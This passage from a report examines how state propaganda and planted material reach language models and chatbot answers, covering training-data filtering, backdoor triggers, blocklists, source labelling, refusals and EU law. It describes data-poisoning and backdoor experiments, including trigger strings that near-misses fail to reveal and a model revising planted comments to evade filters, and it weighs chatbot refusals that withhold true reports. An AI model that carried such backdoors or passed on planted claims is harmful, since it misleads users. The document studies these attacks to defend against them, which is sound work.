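- 40.4% of those passed the test for English.
- 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter.

Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters only slightly more often, so the filters weren't detecting the planted text. The English test protects only developers who want just English text. Without it, about two and a half times as many planted comments would get through, if the other filters worked equally well on other languages.

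A developer can learn more about a document from several scores than from one. *propella-1* (2026) describes small models that label documents in 57 languages on 18 properties, and its release includes labels for more than three billion documents. The models are adapted from Alibaba's Qwen 3, so a developer should check how they label text about Chinese politics before relying on those labels.

### Rewriting web pages

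Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To see what this removes, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages containing planted text, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer | 70.0% |
| The trigger planted with that answer | 6.7% |
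| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |

Rewriting therefore works well against backdoors that depend on odd strings of characters, but poorly against propaganda, which consists of ordinary sentences. A developer could also tell the model to leave out unsupported claims, but the model's political leanings would then influence what stayed. Rewriting billions of pages also costs far more than checking their web addresses.

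### How TildeOpen's makers filtered Russian text

TildeOpen is the best-documented case of a developer filtering state propaganda out of training data. Bergmanis and colleagues describe two steps in their March 2026 paper.

They began by blocking websites in all languages, using public lists and their own. The blocked sites included Russian outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator and the Pravda network. The researchers describe compliance with the EU and Latvian restrictions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

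The remaining Russian text still contained what the developers considered anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they also filtered it by topic. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. If those were of average length, they contained roughly four billion tokens, which would be more than 40% of the size of the developers' Latvian dataset.

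The researchers' reason was that Russian law makes it dangerous to publish other views on these subjects. Criticism of the war can lead to prison, and in December 2022 Russia widened its restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Text from Russia is therefore likely to support the government's position even when the writers have no connection with the state.

Nobody has measured whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues didn't test TildeOpen for political bias. They say that suitable tests don't exist for most of its languages, and they acknowledge that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Training a second model of that size without the filter would have cost too much, but training two small models, one with the deleted documents and one without, would give a first answer for much less money.

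### Does such filtering impose a political view?

Deleting whole topics removes propaganda, but also an exile's article against the war, a family's memories of Soviet deportation and advice for gay teenagers. A Russian speaker in Riga could reasonably object that a company has decided which subjects a model may learn about in her language. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forum discussions.

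They reply that unfiltered text isn't neutral either, because the Russian government has already suppressed one side of the argument. This is a good argument for blocking state outlets but a weaker one for deleting topics, because that also removes the few Russian-language writers who disagree with their government. Giving independent Russian-language outlets more weight would address the same imbalance and still let the model learn about the subject in Russian.

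The researchers also justify treating Russian differently by saying that people writing in TildeOpen's other languages can express a range of views. That is doubtful for at least Serbian. In Li and colleagues' data, state-controlled outlets supplied 6.7% of pages in Latin-script Serbian, compared with 0.9% in Russian. These figures don't measure censorship of other websites, which is probably worse in Russia, but they suggest that Serbian also needed checking.

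Losing 5% of the documents matters little in a language as large as Russian, but in a small language a filter can remove a substantial part of the professionally edited text, and the model may write worse as a result. Blocking every controlled outlet would remove about 10% of the Uyghur pages that Li and colleagues counted and nearly 5% of the Belarusian ones. A developer could reduce the loss by removing only those outlets' political pages and keeping others, such as football reports, which are just as useful for learning the language.

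### A filter that may have backfired

The closest thing to a test of propaganda filtering comes from Lapa, a Ukrainian model that university researchers adapted from Google's Gemma 3. The researchers scored their training text for propaganda and disinformation. They write on the Lapa LLM website that tests show the filtering was effective, but they give no figures.

An independent audit, Kamińska and Klynina's *Friend or Foe?* (2026), had less encouraging results. It compared Lapa with Gemma 3 and two other models adapted from it, Saiga (made for Russian speakers) and MamayLM (a Ukrainian model from a Bulgarian institute). For each of ten disputed subjects, the models had to divide 100% between the internationally recognised account and the Russian government's. The table shows the Russian-language results for the version of the test that asked the models to weigh the arguments as a neutral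 historian would.

| Model | Average probability given to the recognised account |
|---|---|
| Saiga | 78% |
| MamayLM | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 70% |
| Lapa | 50.5% |

The largest gap was on whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime". Saiga gave the recognised account 95% and Lapa 30%, although both listed much the same facts. Saiga's answer described the Russian claims as propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as legitimate counterarguments.

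Lapa's developers also changed Gemma's vocabulary and trained it on many kinds of new text, so this isn't a controlled test of the filter. Filtering may have helped while something else did more harm. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training text contained more writing that disputes these narratives. If so, a propaganda filter could make a model easier to mislead by removing articles that quote false claims to refute them, since those articles share many words with the propaganda. This is speculative, but developers should check for it by reading a sample of what their filters remove.

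### Finding planted material after training

A developer who has kept the training text can search it directly, so a completion test is mainly useful for showing what the model has memorised. Bergmanis and colleagues ran such a test on TildeOpen, giving it the first half of 965 documents from the end of its training data and comparing its continuations with the originals. The two overlapped substantially in 51 cases, of which 42 were translations, computer code or mathematics. The other nine included an Estonian medical text that had appeared at least five times in the data. A completion test is therefore more likely to reveal a press release that many sites copied than a claim that a contractor reworded 500 times.

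Asking a model the same question in several languages can reveal a slant without access to the training data. But a company could hide the differences between the answers by secretly translating every question into English, or by extensive further training. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove only a visible symptom of the state's influence.

The form of a question can matter as much as its language. When Gemma 3 was asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, it gave that view 75% in a short conversational answer but only 35% when asked to rank the arguments. In the 35% answer, it also wrote that the evidence for a distinct nation was "significantly stronger", so a tester who looked only at the number would have misread the answer. Auditors should ask each question in several forms and read the full replies.

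Backdoors are harder to find because ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues also tried strings that closely resembled their triggers, and the models mostly behaved normally. If "Brenjik" were the trigger, a tester who tried "Brenijk" would probably notice nothing. Developers can search their training data for rare strings that always come before the same strange behaviour, but a trigger made of common words wouldn't stand out. They can also compare a model's internal activity with that of a related model, which is how other researchers found Qwen 2.5's slant on Chinese politics. This can point to a suspicious subject, but it is less likely to find a secret string, since the test prompts would still have to include that string.

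### Repairing a model

A developer can't predict how quickly further training on clean text will weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried this on three versions of the German-switching backdoor, one weakened faster than another at first but was stronger than it after 3,000 steps, or about 2% of the model's full training. Early weakening is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor will disappear.

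Removing what a model learned from particular documents is harder still, and research cited by Waight and colleagues suggests that it is difficult to do without damaging the model. If developers know which claim to correct, they can usually get most of the benefit by training the model on accurate statements instead, which worked well in the experiment on false capitals.

Planted material is much easier to find after training if the developer keeps a searchable copy of the training text. When investigators expose a campaign, the developer can search for its web addresses and wording, list the claims that entered the training data, and question the model about each one. If the text entered only in a late stage of training, the developer may also be able to return to a version of the model saved before that stage. Returning to an earlier version wouldn't help with propaganda scattered throughout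 pretraining.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders mostly can't tell whether leading developers do any of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies revealed least about their training data and computing power. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

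Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also reports that, among the six companies it has covered since 2023, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top. But a high total score doesn't mean that a company is open about its data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque on that subject. Meta described its filters for Llama 3 in some detail but published no technical report for Llama 4.

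Smaller projects have been more open. Lapa's developers published about 25 datasets and their filtering methods. Bergmanis and colleagues described TildeOpen's data sources and filters partly to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

Publishing a company's filters may not help attackers get past them. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise planted comments using feedback from a public set of filters. The revisions didn't significantly increase the share that survived. More skilled attackers might do better, but the result weakens the case for keeping filters secret. A company could also publish how many pages from known influence operations it found and removed without revealing how its other filters work.

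## How should a chatbot answer when sources are thin or hostile?

When a chatbot can find only a few sources, or only hostile ones, the most useful response is usually to name who is making the claim and say that no independent source has confirmed it. Blocking sites and declining to answer are blunter defences that can keep people from learning things they need to know. All three defences apply when someone asks a question, so a company can change them without retraining its model.

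Suppose Karsia and Lodova are at war. On Saturday, a group that maps the fighting shows Orlen, a village near Brenik, under Lodovan control. On Sunday, Karsia's defence ministry announces that its troops have captured Orlen. Two Karsian state news sites carry the announcement, and a business site in a third country copies it. Lodova's army hasn't commented. A student asks a chatbot whether Karsia has captured the village.

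| Defence | Possible answer | What the student gains | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, Karsia captured Orlen on Sunday. | A quick answer | Any sign that this is one army's word |
| Excluding Karsian state sites | Yes, according to a business news site. | Nothing, because the site copied the announcement | The fact that the claim comes from Karsia |
| Ranking the mapping group first | No, Lodova holds Orlen. | The best independent evidence | Any news since Saturday |
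| Attributing the claim | Karsia's defence ministry says its troops captured Orlen. | The origin of the claim | A verdict on whether it is true |
| Labelling the sources | The sites reporting this belong to the Karsian government. | A reason for caution | Little, if the label is right |
| Warning of thin coverage | I found no independent confirmation. | The knowledge that the question is open | A definite answer |
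| Drawing on both sides | Karsia says it captured Orlen. Lodova hasn't commented. | Lodova's position, once there is one | Accuracy, if one side has much better evidence |
| Checking repeated tries | My answers to this question vary, so treat it as unsettled. | A warning that the chatbot is unreliable here | Time, and any explanation of the disagreement |
| Declining | I can't discuss current fighting. | Protection from a false answer | Everything else, including a true report |

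Several of these defences work better together. A chatbot that combines them might answer, "Karsia's defence ministry announced on Sunday that its troops had captured Orlen. I found the claim only in Karsian state media and on a site that copied it. A map from Saturday showed the village under Lodovan control, and Lodova hasn't commented."

That answer is accurate whether or not the village has fallen, which matters because armies' announcements are often true. If 60 of every 100 such announcements were true, a chatbot that always repeated them as fact would be wrong 40 times, and one that always denied them 60 times. Someone with family in Orlen would also want to hear about the announcement on Sunday, before anyone could confirm it.

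### Blocking hostile sites

GDI tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the claims about as often as before. The two totals were 10 and 13 out of 34. With so few answers, chance alone can produce a gap of about 20 percentage points, so the list may have helped, done nothing or made the answers slightly worse.

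A blocklist can block every site on it and still leave a chatbot's answers unchanged, most simply because other sites carry the same claims. RT and Sputnik run identical copies of their websites at addresses not yet blocked, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can*. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes another route for the same material. Blocking a site also does not fill the data void. The model may have learned the claim in training or accepted it from the wording of the question.

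Claude also agreed with the claim in at most 13 answers, so there were few endorsements to prevent. Listed sites appeared in the results for 30 answers, so in at least 17 of them Claude had found a hostile site but did not endorse the claim.

Blocking state outlets may also hide where a claim came from. When Claude answered GDI's question about the village of Volnoye, it warned that every report it had found came from Sputnik or TASS. If a blocklist had removed both outlets but left sites that had copied them, the claim might have looked more independent than it was. Mistral's results also suggest that avoiding the best-known state outlets isn't enough. GDI never saw Mistral read TASS, RT or Sputnik, yet Mistral presented claims as true more often than Claude, which did read them.

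Exclusion lists are still worth using against sites like those of the Pravda network, which do no reporting of their own. They also reduce how many readers chatbots send there. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last three months of 2025. But developers should judge a list by how it changes a chatbot's answers, including their warnings and attributions, and testing that would require hundreds of questions.

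### Ranking, labels and warnings

Ranking sources is less drastic than blocking them, since a low-ranked page can still appear when there is nothing better. Products already differ in which sources they favour. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels group that studies disinformation, summarises a German study that put 675 queries to five AI systems. ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews used more government and civil-society sources. Favouring official sources makes sense for a question about tax rates, but for the question about Orlen it would put Karsia's defence ministry at the top.

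It can also reward impostors such as the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the sanctioned Russian organisation in Demos's audit, which presents itself as a human rights group. The researchers told Nilsson-Julien that its documents contain hundreds of small technical details that make them more visible to AI systems. A growing industry sells similar techniques to ordinary brands under the name *generative engine optimisation*. The researchers don't accuse those companies of working for states, but they think a state could easily adopt the methods.

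A label would help, because a user needs no expertise to be careful with a source described as "a Russian organisation under EU sanctions". GDI believes a chatbot may cite even a sanctioned site if it names the source, puts the claim in context and makes clear when no reputable outlet has confirmed it. That seems right for most questions, but this approach works only for sites whose ownership is already known, and new front sites appear all the time.

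A chatbot can warn that coverage is thin without knowing who owns a site. To do this, it needs to estimate how many independent sources support a claim, which is harder than counting links. Four pages about Orlen might look like good coverage, but if one is the ministry's announcement and the other three repeat it, there is only one source. Software can detect copied text and recent publication dates fairly easily, but detecting that two differently worded articles rely on the same press release is harder.

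The warning should also be specific. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes an Anthropic election banner cautioning that Claude's information may be out of date. That is true of every chatbot, and people soon stop reading a notice that appears every time. A warning such as "Only Karsian state media have reported this" is more useful because readers can act on it.

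Some developers may prefer to supply good sources themselves. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, summarises a study led by Matthew DeVerna. The study found that leading models checked facts poorly even with web search, but did better when researchers gave them high-quality evidence. Supplying evidence may therefore help with old falsehoods that keep returning, but it wouldn't help in the Orlen case on Sunday evening, because nobody has checked the claim yet.

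### Drawing on every party to a dispute

In Li and colleagues' experiment on territorial disputes, giving models state media from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages but less likely to match Wikipedia, the reference. To see how both can happen, suppose three people ask which country the invented town of Brenik belongs to, one in Karsian, one in Lodovan and one in English. The reference answer is Lodova, but Karsia's outlets have published far more about the town. If the model follows the larger volume of coverage, it could answer "Karsia" in all three languages, which would be consistent but wouldn't match the reference.

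| Articles the model receives | Karsian answer | Lodovan answer | English answer | Pairs of answers that agree | Does the English answer match the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state's, depending on the language | Karsia | Lodova | Lodova | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| All claimants', pooled | Karsia | Karsia | Karsia | 3 of 3 | No |

Pooling gives all three people the same articles, so they tend to get the same answer, and the side that publishes most is most likely to supply it. The imbalance can be enormous, as between Russian and Ukrainian state media in English. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the match is poorer because a mixture of conflicting arguments draws models away from the reference, though both explanations could be true.

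A developer could limit the first problem by retrieving the same number of articles from each claimant and having the model report who controls the town and who claims it. Li and colleagues' models received whichever articles were closest to the question and had to name one country, so the experiment didn't test this approach. Retrieving equal numbers is better suited to asking who *ought* to govern Brenik than to asking whether a referendum took place in 1994. If the referendum never happened, five articles from each side would make a fabricated claim look like a legitimate position in a debate.

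Some models in Demos's audit made the same mistake with fabricated claims about Ukraine. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nilsson-Julien that Claude is meant to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. That is a good rule for opinions, but chatbots need a separate rule for facts.

### Repeated tries and other languages

Mistral's changing answers about Volnoye suggest another check, in which a system answers the same question several times and treats disagreement as a sign of weak evidence. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* did this across languages in its September 2026 audits. It asked Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus why a court had annulled the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election. In two of three rounds, the model's Russian answer confirmed the annulment, but its English and Romanian answers denied it. Comparing the answers would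 have caught the error, but accepting the majority answer would not, because two of the three were wrong in the same way.

Some disagreements between a model's answers in different languages are only about wording. Grok 4.6 called Marine Le Pen's party pro-Russian in Ukrainian and rejected the label in French, but it acknowledged the party's ties to Russia in both languages and used a narrower meaning of "pro-Russian" in French. A program that flagged every difference would flag this one. A worse problem is that comparing languages can't catch a model that gives the same wrong answer in all of them, a limit Policy Genome acknowledges.

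Comparing the sources chatbots find in each language may be more useful than comparing their verdicts. Search results from Russian state or state-linked media appeared with 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. The models may not have used all of these results, but a developer could have the chatbot also search in English when a Russian question returns mostly state media.

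Eight tries in each of three languages would mean 24 answers for every question, which is too slow and expensive for ordinary use. Developers could run the full check before releasing a product, and afterwards only on questions where search finds very little.

### Declining to answer

Between two NewsGuard tests reported by beSpacific, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while false answers rose by 17 percentage points and debunkings by 14. If nothing else had changed, then of every 31 questions that chatbots stopped declining, they got 17 wrong and 14 right. In the earlier test, only about a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong, so the refusals may have been concentrated on questions they were likely to get wrong. Other things changed between the tests, so this is only a rough guide to how many false answers refusals prevent and how many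 correct ones they withhold.

People who get a refusal usually look elsewhere. NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested how often different products uncritically showed users false claims spread by foreign states. Chatbots did better than both traditional search engines and the AI summaries above search results. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Orlen may therefore send the student to a less reliable source.

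A state may also want a chatbot to stay silent. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure, which is harsh as a measure of how many people a chatbot misleads, but fair if the user already believes the claim and wants to check it.

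A search product can decline to write a summary and show links instead. *AI and Elections*, by the US election-administration group States United, found Google doing this from about 2 February 2026, apparently more often for questions about elections than for others. Omitting the summary avoids putting a false claim in the product's own words, but in a data void the links may all lead to the people who made the claim.

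### The first hours of a false story

None of these defences works well when a false story is a few hours old and no rebuttal exists. Attributing a claim to its source can also spread a smear, as the fake video about James Talarico shows. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Gemini and Copilot repeated the claim when someone asked whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. "A video posted on X accuses him" would have been an accurate answer, even though the witness was fabricated, and it would still have passed on the accusation.

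A serious accusation against a named person therefore needs a stricter rule than a claim about a village. If a user asks for general news about a candidate, the chatbot could leave out any accusation that no news organisation has investigated. If the user asks about the accusation itself, the chatbot could say that the accusation comes from an unverified video and that no reporter has confirmed the speaker's identity. However, this rule would also make a real former student with a true story wait for a newspaper to check it, and the candidate's opponents would accuse the company of protecting him.

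Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council, holds AI companies responsible for flagging thinly sourced information, especially near elections. In September 2026, about five weeks before the video appeared, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms. Richardson's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) says that Google's Search, AI Overviews and Gemini would provide polling places, registration deadlines and other official information, along with live results from the Associated Press. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that the voting locations come from state and local election administrators.

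These measures protect voters from being sent to the wrong polling station, which is a common aim of election disinformation. But a chatbot can't use official data to answer a question about a candidate's past. Google also bans YouTube videos that mislead people about how, when or where to vote, but the Talarico video didn't do that.

Google's other relevant tool lets users ask whether a picture or video came from AI. It checks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools add and that OpenAI has also adopted for its images. The tool would miss content made with software that adds no such watermark, and someone reading a text answer has no video to test.

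Microsoft came closer to describing the problem when it acknowledged, in an announcement quoted by Brandt, that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context", but Copilot still repeated the Talarico story. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also focuses on official voting information, vote counts and links to sources.

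Google used a stronger safeguard for the 2024 elections, when it restricted answers to election questions in Gemini, AI Overviews and several other products. It also says that AI Overviews don't appear for news searches, but ADM+S, an Australian research centre, examined more than 17,000 search results from 2025 and found that the practice was less clear-cut. The AI Overview about Talarico suggests that this was still the case in October 2026. Withholding summaries about candidates for the first day or two after a new accusation would be much narrower than the 2024 restriction, and probably better.

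### What EU law requires

Since March 2022, the EU has banned the distribution of content from RT, Sputnik and a growing list of other Russian outlets. The ban covers anyone who helps broadcast the outlets' content, by any technical means. DFRLab counts at least 69 individuals and 17 entities connected with Russian media under sanctions by March 2026. Search engines faced this problem before chatbots did, and ISD notes that Google received requests to restrict results from state-affiliated outlets after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

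It is less clear how the EU's ban on RT applies to a chatbot. Reproducing an RT article word for word looks a lot like distributing it. Writing "RT reports that Ukraine shelled the monastery, but independent investigators blame Russia" looks more like journalism. Summaries and links fall somewhere in between. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the sanctions allow no exceptions and that streaming through a sanctioned entity can lead to criminal proceedings, as EU DisinfoLab reported in July 2026. But that case concerned streaming and doesn't settle how the ban applies to a paraphrase.

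Most chatbots will supply material from sanctioned outlets on request. Reporters Without Borders tested this in June and August 2026, and The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced summaries, links and verbatim extracts without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused, which Reporters Without Borders takes as proof that compliance is technically possible. Meta AI's refusal shows that a chatbot can refuse a request that *names* RT, but recognising RT's text on an unrelated website is much harder. Even established platforms struggle with simpler tasks. Nazari's *Sanctioned Russian media entities and individuals’ content accessible on YouTube* documents gaps in Google's enforcement on its own services.

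The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, once the European Commission has designated them. It bans no particular source, so a company could plausibly meet part of this duty by labelling sources and warning users when coverage is thin. The EU adopted the law in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and chatbots don't fit neatly into its categories. ISD judged in October 2025 that ChatGPT was close to the user threshold. Reporters Without Borders now wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is meeting its obligations on disinformation, and to take action against the other companies.

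The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training, and developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. But it doesn't determine which news sources a chatbot may use or how an answer should describe them.

### Who decides which sources are hostile?

Sanctions lists have legal authority, and the people on them can go to court. But they are slow, and they cover only the outlets that governments have agreed to punish. Private lists are faster, but their makers often have a commercial interest in them. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) calls its list of high-risk sites its core output and offers its services to advertisers and technology companies, so it tested a remedy of the kind it provides. To its credit, it published an unfavourable result. NewsGuard, which audits chatbots, has a similar interest. Its *Two Data Filters Appear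 Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) promoted filters as able to "completely" clean affected models. GDI's test gives reason to doubt that claim, because removing a source does not necessarily correct an answer.

List-makers also attract political attacks. Wikipedia's *Global Disinformation Index* records accusations that the organisation is politically biased, and says its funders have included governments and companies that license its list. The US government used an immigration policy to bar the organisation's chief executive, Clare Melford, from the country until a federal court suspended the policy in July 2026, according to the Global Disinformation Index. A company that relies on a single list inherits its mistakes and draws criticism from its opponents.

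Academic databases avoid the commercial interest, but they still depend on judgement. A developer who blocked every outlet that State Media Monitor classed as controlled in 2025 would lose Voice of America and Al Jazeera as well as RT. Labels on ownership and funding are easier to defend than a label like "hostile", because anyone can check them and an outlet can point to an error. Developers could publish the lists they use and give outlets a way to appeal. They could also reserve blocking for sites that copy other sites or lie about who runs them.

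The free-expression objection applies even to an accurate list. People have good reasons to ask what a hostile government claims. A journalist may be writing about the claims, a diplomat may have to answer them, and a Russian speaker in Riga may want to understand what her relatives in Moscow are hearing. Under OpenAI's own principles, ChatGPT shouldn't conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to steer a user. A hidden exclusion list comes close to doing that, however good the motive, and the user can't tell that anything is missing.

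Developers can avoid much of this conflict by distinguishing requests for a source's account from requests for the facts. Someone who asks what RT is reporting about Ukraine already knows the source and wants its account, so a labelled summary isn't deceptive. If a user instead asks what happened in Ukraine, they haven't chosen RT, and the chatbot should give RT's version only if it names the source and includes other evidence. In the EU, the company may not be able to lawfully provide a full account of RT's reporting, even to a user who asks for it. A short, attributed description of RT's claim and an explanation of the restriction would at least tell the user that the claim exists and why they can't read the original there.
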